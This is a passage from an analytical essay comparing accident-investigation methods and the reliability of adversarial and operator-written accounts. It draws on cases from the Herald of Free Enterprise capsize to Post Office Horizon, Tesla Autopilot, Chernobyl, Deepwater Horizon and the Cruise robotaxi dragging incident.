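The psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model treats an organisation's defences as slices of cheese with holes in them, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Analysts list the defences that should have prevented the loss and identify the mistake or fault that got through each one. Then they look for the working conditions that made it likely and the management decisions behind those conditions. Some holes come from routine rule-breaking, which Reason compares in *The Human Contribution* to the muddy tracks people wear across a park where the official paths take too long. Clumsy procedures encourage this rule-breaking, as do workplaces that rarely punish it and rarely reward compliance.

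Rasmussen's AcciMap is a diagram that arranges the causes of an accident by level, with government at the top, then regulators, the company, local managers and the crew, and physical events and equipment at the bottom. Analysts place each decision or event at its level and draw arrows to whatever it influenced. Then they look for decisions made separately that combined to cause harm.

Rasmussen used the Herald to show how this happens. The top levels of an AcciMap of the capsize include the safety rules that allowed undivided car decks. The lower levels include a port whose ramp did not suit the ship, a company that put the ship on that route with fewer officers, and a local manager in a hurry. Each decision could look sensible to the people who made it, and none of them could see how the decisions would combine. Asking five whys would probably have missed most of this. But the AcciMap reduces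 Stanley's sleep to one box among many, and its arrows look the same whether an influence was decisive or merely plausible.

Leveson's CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) treats safety as a problem of control. For a ship to stay safe, someone or something has to enforce certain limits and find out whether they are holding. The analysis has five steps:

1. Analysts define the loss, the dangerous state that led to it and the limits that should have prevented that state.
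2. They draw the control structure: who directs whom or what, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each person, organisation or device in the structure, they work out why its control was inadequate, including what the people involved believed and what pressures they were under.
4. They look for problems across the whole structure, such as poor communication or gradual change that nobody was monitoring.
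5. They recommend changes to the structure.

Applied to the Herald, the analysis would quickly show that the master was responsible for making sure the ship sailed with its doors shut but got no feedback about them.

Why-Because Analysis is the strictest of the five. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, based it on David Lewis's theory of causation. Analysts collect the facts, define the loss and work backwards, linking each event to the earlier events and conditions it needed. Every link has to pass the counterfactual test. Analysts then check whether the causes listed for each event were together enough to guarantee it. If the event could still have failed to happen, a cause is missing. The result is a graph, so anyone who disagrees can dispute a specific link.

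The completeness check is useful for the Herald because open doors alone cannot explain the disaster. In October 1983 her sister ship, the Pride of Free Enterprise, left Dover with her doors open after her assistant bosun fell asleep, and she did not capsize. The graph must also include the low bow, the speed that pushed the bow wave up towards the opening, and the undivided deck. An analyst applying the check would have to look for these other causes even if Stanley had already confessed.

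A Why-Because graph tends to leave out pressure. The demand for early sailings probably made Sabel quicker to leave the car deck, but nobody can show that he would have stayed without it. An AcciMap can include that influence as an arrow, but a strict Why-Because graph has to omit it unless the analyst accepts, as Lewis did, causes that only change the probability of an event.

Methods may matter less than their supporters suggest. In *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, Underwood and Waterson (2013) analysed the 2007 derailment of an express train at Grayrigg, in north-west England, using the ATSB's method (derived from the Swiss cheese model), AcciMap, and STAMP (the theory behind CAST). They concluded that all three allowed a systems analysis and that the Swiss cheese model was still viable. The three differed mainly in how compactly they presented the findings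 and how explicitly they used systems theory.

### Choosing causes and inventing them

Wrigstad and colleagues write that whoever has the authority to explain an event chooses its causes rather than discovers them. Realists about causes reply that choosing among true causes is different from inventing them. The Dali's breaker opened when investigators pulled the wire out, and it would have opened whatever theory of accidents they held. A company and a bereaved family could disagree about whether the missing light on the Herald was the important cause, but still agree on an experiment to test whether such a light would have come on.

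The realists seem to be right about individual links. The stop rule even presupposes this, since the chain has to continue past the point where the investigator stopped. But an account made up of true links can still mislead. Every link in an account of the Herald that stopped with Stanley could pass testing, and readers would still believe that the ferry was safe as long as he woke up. The Navy's selected record on the Iowa had the same problem. So readers need to check the links, and then ask separately what the author would have found by going further.

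Some systems theorists go further. A bulletin from IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, argues that modern plants are too complex for linear models and that causal reasoning is not sufficient either. This is much harder to accept. Many accidents may well involve no broken part, but the low bow, the speed and the open doors are a combination of causes, and each passes the counterfactual test. If an investigator gives up causal reasoning, it is unclear what evidence could show that an explanation is wrong.

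The theorists also disagree about whose methods avoid linear thinking. Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method describes how each job normally varies and how the variations can reinforce each other. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, groups it with the domino and Swiss cheese models as a model built on chains of failures. *Learning from the past for pro-activity* used Hollnagel's method to re-analyse the Herald disaster, and criticised the official investigation for a rather person-centred view of accidents. The criticism is partly fair, since Sheen's job included deciding who was at fault. But his report includes most of the wider causes, among them the ramp, the ballast, the missing officer and the rejected lights.

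### Can a systems account be wrong?

Critics worry that a systems account spreads responsibility so widely that nobody can refute any part of the account. Almost every large organisation has files recording warnings it ignored. Suppose, using invented figures, that an investigator would find such records at 90 per cent of ferry companies whose management had caused a disaster and at 60 per cent of those whose management had not. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5, so finding them should hardly change anyone's mind about whether management caused a disaster. A phrase like "poor safety culture" has the same weakness as the FBI's profile of Hartwig, because it means little without a comparison with organisations that had no accident.

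"What you look for is what you find" has a similar problem. It explains the agreement among the three Swedish investigations by a shared assumption, but if they had disagreed, their different assumptions would have explained that too. Reiman and Rollenhagen, who are sympathetic to the systems view, observe that major accidents have not always overturned a theory of safety, because people explain the accident afterwards in a way that fits the theory. Systems theorists can do this too. Reason himself warned in 1997 that the search for remote causes might have gone too far.

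The people responsible may also hide behind the system. If everyone contributed, a company can talk about "systemic factors" and avoid naming the manager who rejected the lights. When prosecutors charged the Herald's operator and seven individuals with manslaughter, the judge directed the jury in 1990 to acquit the company and the five most senior defendants. That result came from English law, not systems theory, because the prosecution had to prove a senior individual guilty before it could convict the company. But it shows how hard it can be to hold anyone responsible in a large organisation, and an account that names nobody makes it harder.

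Systems theorists answer that a good analysis is more specific than these critics assume. A CAST finding identifies who had a responsibility, what limit they had to enforce and what information they lacked. If investigators had found a working door light on the Herald's bridge, the finding about feedback would have been wrong. The control structure also shows which office made a decision, so it can make responsibility easier to trace. Explaining why someone's action made sense does not excuse it, so answering Dekker's question about Sabel does not settle whether Sabel did his duty.

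Rasmussen also suggested reading accident reports for possible improvements instead of past causes. Engineers can test an improvement by making it and counting accidents. This works well for making ferries safer, but it does not help much in deciding whether an account of one capsize is true, because a useful change need not correct anything that caused it. Recommendations are not a reliable guide to causes. Lundberg and colleagues (2010), in *What you find is not always what you fix*, examined how investigators decide which remedies to recommend based on considerations other than the causes of an accident.

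The systems theorists' answer therefore works for only some of their claims. The claim about the rejected lights can be checked, because the 1985 correspondence shows who asked for them and who refused, and anyone can ask whether a light would have warned Lewry in time. "Sloppiness" is a fair description of the company, but showing that it caused the capsize would take much more evidence, starting with how sloppy the other ferry companies were.

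## Adversarial inquiry

The letters about fitting door lights to the Herald were in the files of the company that had rejected the idea. They became public because Sheen held his investigation as an open hearing, where lawyers for several parties could question the managers. Defenders of adversarial inquiry think damaging facts usually come out this way. A company seldom volunteers a document that could harm it, and a neutral investigator may not know the document exists.

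Courts have two ways to test a self-serving account. Under compelled disclosure (American courts call it discovery), each side must hand over relevant documents, including those that harm its own case. In cross-examination, a lawyer for the other side questions a witness under oath and can use those documents. Public inquiries use both methods. The chair decides which witnesses to call, but people whose reputations are at risk can usually have lawyers present.

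The argument for these tools is that they raise the likelihood ratio. If nobody has challenged an account, its survival is hardly evidence that it is true, because a false account would have survived too. Surviving hostile questions from someone who has read the company's files is much stronger evidence, since a false account would probably have failed.

### Mount Erebus

On 28 November 1979 an Air New Zealand DC-10 on a sightseeing flight over Antarctica flew into the slopes of Mount Erebus, killing all 257 people aboard. Ron Chippindale, the chief inspector of air accidents, wrote the first official account. According to Te Ara's *The Erebus disaster*, he found that the pilots had been flying too low in whiteout, a condition in which rising snow looks like flat ground. The pilots could not respond to this finding, and Chippindale's office belonged to the Ministry of Transport, whose Civil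 Aviation Division was responsible for overseeing such flights.

In June 1980 the government appointed a High Court judge, Peter Mahon, to hold a royal commission. The New Zealand Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission to Inquire into the Crash* (1981) lists lawyers for the airline, the manufacturer, the Civil Aviation Division, the passengers' estates and the first officer's estate, and jointly for the captain's estate and the pilots' union. Mahon heard 75 days of evidence, which filled 3,083 pages. He also interviewed 15 people overseas and visited the crash site.

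The hearings shifted attention from the crew to the airline. About six hours before take-off, airline staff had changed the coordinates that the crew would load into the aircraft's navigation computer. According to LawLink (2020), this moved the end of the route about 27 miles east, so that the aircraft would fly straight at Erebus instead of over the flat ice of McMurdo Sound. Nobody told the crew. *DC10 crash blamed on omissions by airline*, a 1981 newspaper report, lists among Mahon's findings that the captain, Jim Collins, had plotted the old route on maps and in his own atlas the night before. He therefore had good reason to think he was flying over flat ice.

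Chippindale had known about the change, but erebus.co.nz's *Chippindale Report* complains that he paid little attention to why it happened or what followed from it. The pilots' association runs that site, so it has a side in the dispute, but the complaint fits the difference between the two reports. Mahon cleared the crew. According to NZHistory, he called the airline's mistake over the route the "single dominant and effective cause" and blamed the airline's administrative procedures more than the individuals who made the mistake.

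Both men had identified real causes. On the old route, the aircraft could have flown low without hitting the mountain. On the new one, it would have cleared the mountain if it had stayed above about 12,450 feet. The hearings gave a much better explanation of why experienced pilots flew low where they did, but the counterfactual test does not support treating either cause as the only one. In 1988 a US judge heard a claim, brought on behalf of 16 of the dead crew members, that American air traffic controllers should have warned the flight. The judge cleared the controllers and blamed both the airline and the flight crew (NZHistory's *Court action following Erebus disaster inquiry*).

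### The Post Office's computer

Horizon is the accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office. When it showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office usually concluded that the subpostmaster running the branch had stolen or lost the money. It maintained that Horizon was reliable, and denied that anyone could alter a branch's accounts from outside without the subpostmaster knowing. Courts across the UK wrongly convicted about 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015, according to *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025).

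A group of 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. Their lawyers obtained Fujitsu's internal log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted disclosing. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified for them that support staff had been able to insert transactions into branch accounts. A Fujitsu manager disputed this in his first written statement, but after Roll gave more detail, he accepted that it had been possible. According to the High Court record, the Post Office asked the judge, Peter Fraser, to step down partway through the trial, but he refused.

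In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (December 2019), Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. He compared the Post Office's denials to insisting that the earth is flat. His appendix, *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects*, lists the faults and the years in which branches experienced them. The Post Office settled for £58 million, most of which went on legal fees, according to City AM's *Post Office chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and ruled that the prosecutions had been an abuse of process.

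The public inquiry went further into who knew about Horizon's faults. Its chair, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, heard from 298 witnesses and had nearly 2.3 million pages of documents, according to the NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide*. In his first volume, published in July 2025, he concluded that senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. He added that many witnesses had been "very reluctant to accept it".

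Horizon is also the hardest case for defenders of adversarial inquiry, because adversarial courts produced the wrongful convictions. Some defendants pleaded guilty, often to avoid a more serious charge. Those who fought rarely had the error log or the money for a computer expert, and English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary. Under those conditions, a false account of a branch's losses could survive questioning about as easily as a true one, so a conviction was little better evidence than the Post Office's own claim. The 555 claimants did better because they could pool their evidence and had outside funding. How far a verdict can be trusted therefore depends partly on what evidence the losing side could see.

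### The missing Tesla data

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its driver-assistance system, Autopilot. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV whose occupants were standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

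Tesla said that McGee alone had caused the crash. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes blaming the driver as the company's usual strategy, which had worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking. Angulo and Benavides's family argued that defects in Autopilot had contributed. To show what the car had detected, they wanted the "snapshot", a package of camera and sensor data that a Tesla normally sends to the company after a crash.

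The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes what followed. The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla produced video from the forward-facing cameras and some logs, but told the plaintiffs it had searched its servers and concluded the car had never sent a snapshot. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Both sides inspected them that October, and Tesla extracted more log data but no snapshot. The plaintiffs' experts then recovered the complete snapshot from the same hardware, along with evidence that the car had transmitted it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla admitted that it had held the data from the start.

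The police had the computers but did not get this far. The Spokesman-Review recounts that the plaintiffs brought in a hacker who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. Electrek (2025), drawing on the trial transcript, reports that the upload happened within about three minutes of the crash and that the car then deleted its own copy. It treats the whole affair as deliberate deception.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of trying to delete the data and of steering a police investigator away from it. Tesla said that two ways of searching its index had both failed, and that this was a reasonable mistake or at worst carelessness. The judge, Beth Bloom, found that the company had possessed the data "all along" but granted only part of the plaintiffs' request for penalties. She rejected the accusation of bad faith, according to Tesla's motion after the trial (Tesla, 2025). At trial, jurors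 saw a deposition in which a Tesla engineer could not explain how the data had been permanently deleted or moved (Bolado (2025), in *Deleted Data, Juror DQ Heat Up Tesla Fatal Crash Trial*). Compulsion had shown that Tesla's statement was false, but not why Tesla made it.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and awarded $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the plaintiffs defended the verdict in September (Curley 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness,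 not a defect in the car, had caused the crash (Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

### Accusing people who cannot answer

Lawyers who spend months looking for concealment may see more of it than there was. Mahon believed that airline witnesses had lied to him and had planned it together. erebus.co.nz's *Hon. Justice Peter Mahon* quotes his references to "a pre-determined plan of deception" and "an orchestrated litany of lies". He ordered the airline to pay $150,000 towards the cost of the inquiry.

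The airline, its chief executive and another executive went to court. New Zealand's Court of Appeal quashed the costs order, and in October 1983 the Privy Council in London, then the country's highest court, dismissed Mahon's appeal. *Peter Thomas Mahon Appellant and Air New Zealand Ltd. and Others Respondents* (1983) applied two rules of fairness. A finding must rest on evidence that tends to prove it, and anyone it would harm must have a chance to answer. Mahon had broken both rules, because the evidence did not establish a plan and he had never told the executives that he might find that there was one.

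The courts did not change his explanation of the crash, which *Court of Appeal Judgement* on erebus.co.nz stresses they had no power to review. The Privy Council praised his "brilliant and painstaking investigative work". LawLink points out that no court formally struck the offending passages from his report, so people can still quote them as if they were valid.

Mahon thought it absurd that a judge should have to warn witnesses that he might not believe them. His view was reasonable as applied to disbelief, because any witness under cross-examination knows that risk. But claiming that witnesses planned their false statements together is different from disbelieving them. Employees who each fear for their jobs may tell much the same falsehood without agreeing on it, so similar false statements are weak evidence of a conspiracy. To show a plan, Mahon needed evidence of coordination, such as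 instructions or a meeting.

Later evidence suggests that the airline's account was false, and perhaps knowingly false, but it does not show that the witnesses coordinated their evidence. A lawyer who had assisted Mahon told the NZ Herald (2019) that material found too late for the inquiry had proved the judge right. This material strongly suggests that the airline knew its pilots expected to fly down McMurdo Sound, contrary to its position at the hearings.

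To prevent this kind of unfairness, the chair of a British inquiry must now write to everyone he or she intends to criticise and consider their replies before publishing. This delays publication. The Horizon inquiry finished its hearings in December 2024. Williams wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (July 2026) that he had sent warning letters for two of the five remaining volumes, and that the report was still some months from publication. Police are waiting for it before they recommend charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*. The delay seems worth accepting for findings about individuals. It is harder to justify for findings about software, which has no reputation to protect, though Williams argues that readers need the main volumes together to understand them.

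### Silent witnesses and chosen experts

Safety investigators object that the threat of liability silences the people who know most, as it did the Dali's engine-room crew in the civil case. The Horizon inquiry gives this objection some support. By mid-2025 the police were investigating more than 45 people, seven of them as main suspects. Witnesses had to attend the inquiry but could not be forced to be candid, and Williams's complaint about reluctance suggests that many were not.

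The usual defence of adversarial inquiry is that a good cross-examiner does not need candid witnesses. An email or error log from before the dispute shows what someone knew when they had less reason to disguise it, and the witness then has to explain that document in public. This worked against Fujitsu's first denial of outside access, although it also took a former employee who was willing to talk. It works less well for motives. Tesla's documents and witnesses never established whether someone had hidden the snapshot or the search was simply poor.

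Liability also gives companies a reason to search badly. The federal courts only partly counter this incentive, because judges usually reserve the harshest penalties for parties who disobeyed an order wilfully or in bad faith and thereby harmed the other side's case. A careless search may therefore do a company little harm, especially if its opponents find the data in time for trial. But without the prospect of damages, the plaintiffs would have had trouble paying anyone to take the computers apart.

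Experts raise a different difficulty, since each side hires its own and prefers those who agree with it. A judge can reduce the effect of this bias by making the experts confer. In the Horizon case, the two sides' experts agreed that there was strong evidence that between 12 and 29 distinct bugs had lasting effects on branch accounts. This remarkable concession from the Post Office's side left Fraser a much smaller dispute to decide. The Post Office's expert also argued from statistics that bugs could explain very little of the claimants' losses, but Fraser rejected the analysis. Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, conclude that parties should advance a realistic case and carefully considered evidence. They were the claimants' barristers, but the Post Office would have fared much better if it had followed that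 advice.

Bloom was less successful in narrowing the dispute over Autopilot. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida excluded some of both sides' expert evidence before the trial. The plaintiffs' remaining experts said that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, watched the driver with a camera, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. Tesla replied that no car on sale in 2019 had all these features, and that tests showed even the most advanced models of that year could not have avoided a crash at McGee's speed. McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's braking. He also admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention.

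That admission does not rule out the car's design as a cause. In June 2025 Bloom ruled that a jury could find Autopilot's defects a "substantial factor", partly because McGee testified that he had expected the system to avoid the collision (Stempel (2025), in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). Inattention and bad design can both be causes without which a crash would not have happened. It is harder to tell whether repeated warnings from a camera, or a system that could not be engaged on that road, would have kept him looking ahead, because no expert could rerun that night with a different car. By Tesla's count, he had already ignored several warnings in the 75 seconds before impact.

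### Concealment and technical causes

The recovered snapshot was evidence both of what the car had detected and of how Tesla had behaved, and the trial did not keep these two uses separate. The data helped to show what the car had detected. The plaintiffs had earlier argued from the log data that the radar picked up the SUV more than 350 feet away, which is just under four seconds at 62 mph. The fact that the snapshot had been missing also suggested that Tesla had something to hide, and the plaintiffs' lawyers told jurors that it showed "consciousness of guilt". The conclusion they wanted is called an adverse inference. According to Tesla's motion, the plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings later told the press that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up.

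Tesla has every reason to exaggerate this point, but it is fair, because how a company handled data after a crash is little evidence of whether a different design would have prevented it. The verdict is also hard to use as a technical finding because the jury heard three theories of bad design and one of inadequate warnings, and Tesla argues that nothing in the record shows which of them persuaded it. The jurors assigned Tesla 33 per cent of the responsibility, but that figure does not measure how much of the crash Autopilot caused.

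Fraser's judgment is far more useful to an engineer because he explained his finding on each bug. But he was deciding whether Horizon could produce false shortfalls and how often it had gone wrong, and the case settled before the court had tried most claimants' individual losses. Many subpostmasters still do not know which fault, if any, caused the shortfall in their branch. Civil courts stop when they have decided enough to resolve the claim, and they need only find that something is more likely than not, which is a lower standard than the 66 per cent the ATSB uses for a contributing factor.

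Experiments could confirm the Dali's loose wire, but not what Synergy's managers knew about the flushing pump. A trial in which prosecutors can confront the company's staff with their own messages is more likely to settle that.

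## Accounts by those who run the system

The main argument for letting the people who run a system explain its failures is that they know where the records are and which alarms mean nothing, and they can start before the evidence disappears. Within a day, a company can read the messages that show what its staff knew, but prosecutors may need years to obtain them. Hyundai's engineers, who knew the Dali's switchboard, found one loose wire among thousands. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, BP published its explanation in under five months, while the final federal report took 17 months and the main court ruling more than four years.

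Companies also have a practical reason to find the truth, since they often still run other ships, rigs or servers of the same kind. And most failures are too small to interest a safety board or a court, so the operator's account is the only one, as it is for most incidents at AI companies. Defenders of these accounts add that people will describe their own mistakes if nobody punishes them for it, a claim that aviation has tested for half a century.

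### Reporting without punishment

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a ridge in Virginia. Another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same ridge six weeks earlier, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed. According to AOPA, the US pilots' association, the investigation exposed this lack of information sharing and led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, then decided it would work better if the reports went to someone other than the agency that punishes pilots. NASA has run the system since April 1976.

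A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a description of what went wrong. NASA's staff can contact the reporter for more detail. They then return the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, keep no copy, and delete anything else that might identify people. If the FAA learns about the incident some other way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) it imposes no fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

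- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has found no other violation by that person in the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it.

The returned strip proves that the pilot filed a report on the incident, and the FAA does not ask to see the report. A pilot therefore gains very little by making the report more flattering, which is unusual for an account of a failure.

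The system has received over 1.5 million reports, according to Boldmethod, a flight-training site. AOPA notes that pilots often file to get the waiver, so the protection attracts some reports. The total doesn't show how many people would have reported without it. When the FAA moved to narrow the original immunity in 1979, critics warned of a return to ignorance, yet the system kept growing. Perhaps people needed less protection than the critics thought, or perhaps the growth of air travel hid the loss of reports.

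After a 2001 Danish law promised air traffic controllers confidentiality and freedom from punishment, they filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) by the industry group GAIN. The law also made reporting compulsory, so the promise cannot be credited with the whole increase, although a duty to report is hard to enforce when nobody else saw the mistake.

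These figures measure candour about whether something happened, and show much less about whether the reports are accurate. NASA does not check each report against radar or flight recorders, and once it has returned the strip it cannot ask the reporter questions. The confidentiality that persuades people to write also makes their reports hard to verify. The number of reports about a hazard does not show how common it is, because a pilot who fears a penalty has more reason to file. The reports can establish that a problem exists, especially when several people describe it independently. Reports about accidents are not protected, and NASA passes them to the NTSB and the FAA with the names attached.

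Software companies have adapted the idea for outages. In a blameless postmortem, the engineers who ran the failed service write down the outage's effect on users, a timeline built from logs and chat messages, the causes, and a list of repairs with someone responsible for each. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) asks writers to assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, which is close to Dekker's method. Colleagues who know the system review the draft and can catch errors that an outsider would miss.

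The support for promising engineers that they will keep their jobs after a failure comes mostly from companies that do this. The practice's weakness is that the employer has no similar protection and may still lose customers or be fined by regulators. Without writing anything false, an editor can turn a candid internal draft into a published version that protects the company. Outsiders rarely see both versions, but when a failure is big enough, they can compare the operator's account with a later independent one.

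### Chernobyl, 1986 and 1992

On 26 April 1986, reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test of whether a turbine that had lost its steam could power pumps while it slowed down. Four months later, Soviet scientists and engineers explained the accident to more than 500 experts in Vienna. In the following week, an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (INSAG) wrote up their evidence as the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually called INSAG-1. The group called the Soviet presentation "frank and open" and concluded that errors and violations of procedures "were the major factors". It also warned that it would be surprised if every detail proved correct.

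Six years later, INSAG used two newer Soviet investigations to revise this account in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7. The revision dropped much of the list of violations.

| INSAG in 1986 | INSAG in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Rules forbade running the reactor continuously below 700 megawatts of heat. | No such rule existed, though one should have. |
| The operators broke procedure by isolating the emergency cooling system. | The chief engineer could authorise this and had done so. It did not affect the explosion. |
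| They blocked a shutdown signal that would have saved the reactor. | Procedures required them to block it at low power, and a shutdown at that point might have destroyed the reactor sooner. |
| They disabled the shutdown on low water level in the steam drums. | Protection at the lower of two levels stayed in force throughout. |
| An operator's error made the power collapse to 30 megawatts. | The cause is unknown, and the control system may have failed. |
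| They left too few control rods in the core. | They did, but probably did not know the figure and did not understand the main danger. |

The largest change concerned the control rods, which stop the reaction by absorbing neutrons. INSAG-1 had described one of the reactor's design problems. Water in the core also absorbs neutrons, so when it boiled, the power could rise and boil more of it. The Soviet experts had left out a second problem. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. The rod then took 18 seconds to insert fully. As it came down, the graphite pushed this water out, and the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before the absorber arrived.

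At 1:23:40 a.m., with nearly all the rods raised, the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button. In the 1986 account, the rods were too slow to save the reactor. By 1992, INSAG thought that lowering the rods had probably contributed decisively to the surge. Engineers at Ignalina, a plant of the same type in Lithuania, had discovered this effect in 1983. The reactor's chief design engineer told the other plants about it and promised changes, but made none.

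Western analysts found the omission using data the Soviet experts had disclosed in Vienna. They put the data on the rods and the distribution of power into their own models and had trouble reproducing the surge from steam alone. They then proposed the rods as another mechanism, and Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. An account with a serious gap can therefore still be useful if it includes enough data for others to find the gap.

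INSAG's members accepted the Soviet explanation in 1986 because it was plausible. They did not try to develop alternatives, and they lacked the evidence to judge whether the plant's rules and procedures suited the reactor's design. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that Western nuclear professionals, anxious to reassure the public at home, endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error.

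In its revision, INSAG still faulted the operators for changing the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power, and for putting the rods where they could not have stopped the reactor quickly even with a better design. INSAG did not claim to be certain what started the surge, but argued that this hardly mattered because any of several design flaws could have caused such an accident. That reasoning is sensible for someone redesigning the reactor, but it leaves the account of the cause incomplete.

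Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International to dispute the claim that the high flow of coolant had made water start boiling at the very bottom of the core. A Soviet court had sentenced him to ten years in prison, so he had a strong motive to blame the reactor's design, but other engineers can check his argument about the coolant.

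### Deepwater Horizon

The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was finishing BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010 when gas came up the well and exploded, killing 11 people. The well leaked for 87 days. Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton had supplied the cement that was supposed to seal the well, so the three companies had reason to blame one another.

BP's head of safety, Mark Bly, led the company's investigation of the Deepwater Horizon accident with a team of more than 50 specialists from inside and outside BP, according to IMechE, the British mechanical engineers' institution. He told reporters that "it was a completely independent process", the Oil & Gas Journal reported. However, the preface to BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010) describes the team as internal and its report as produced exclusively for BP. It also states that the team did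 not assess the evidence against legal standards of causation or liability.

BP's investigators identified eight failures. Two barriers at the bottom of the well, including the cement around the pipe, did not hold back the oil and gas. BP and Transocean staff on the rig misread a pressure test as proof that the well was sealed. The crew noticed the inflow late, failed to control it, and routed it to equipment that vented gas over the rig, where the safety systems did not prevent a fire. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, did not seal the well. The investigators concluded that no single action had caused the disaster and described a "complex and interlinked series" of failures, according to PBS's *8 Key Failures Led to Gulf Oil Spill, BP Report Says* (2010).

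This conclusion was reasonable, and it was convenient for BP, which had designed the well. The Miami Herald (2010) reported that Transocean called BP's report self-serving and said it concealed BP's "fatally flawed well design" and a series of cost-saving decisions. Congressman Ed Markey said BP had explicitly accepted responsibility for half of one of the report's eight findings. Transocean's complaint was just as self-serving, and its own report the following year blamed BP's decisions.

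The independent inquiries agreed with much of BP's sequence of events, including the failed cement, the misread test and the late response, but differed from BP on the underlying causes. In January 2011, a national commission appointed by President Obama blamed management failures for most of the three companies' mistakes and noted that many of the riskier choices had saved time and money. BP replied that the commission, like its own team, had found multiple causes involving multiple parties (ABC13's *Commission releases key findings of BP oil spill investigation*). BP responded similarly that September to a federal report that held it chiefly responsible (Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Report on Deepwater Horizon Fixes Chief Blame on BP*, 2011).

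In September 2014 Judge Carl Barbier of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana assigned 67 per cent of the fault to BP, 30 per cent to Transocean and 3 per cent to Halliburton. His ruling, *In re: Oil Spill by the Oil Rig "Deepwater Horizon"* (2014), described BP's conduct as reckless and attributed the spill to its gross negligence and wilful misconduct. It would be hard to predict the judge's figures from BP's report, though shares of fault do not measure causation and Markey's count was a political jab. Bly's team had described what failed on the rig and in the well, but did not ask why BP's managers made the decisions they did.

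The case also weakens two arguments for self-investigation, access and speed. Bly's team had limited access to witnesses and information from Transocean and Halliburton. When several companies run a system together, each is an insider for only part of it. Speed was also a drawback, because BP published before anyone had taken the blowout preventer apart. Specialists who later did so concluded that pressure had buckled the drill pipe and pushed it off centre, where the preventer's blades could not cut it properly.

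### The Cruise robotaxi

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told the authorities, and Cruise (2024) published the findings. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors, but no regulators. They found that at 3:45 a.m., about six hours after the crash, an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved one or two car lengths, apparently with the woman beneath it. Senior managers were discussing this by the early morning. More than 100 employees knew before the company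 first briefed officials later that day.

In those briefings Cruise meant to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and let it "speak for itself". What people learned depended on which meeting they attended:

- The city's transport agency, police and fire department saw the whole video, and Cruise's staff say they discussed the dragging with them.
- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, saw a video that kept freezing. At one point the presenter paused it after the first impact, took questions and never restarted it. Nobody mentioned the dragging, although notes from the preparatory meeting record a Cruise lawyer's view that it was the "biggest issue candidly".
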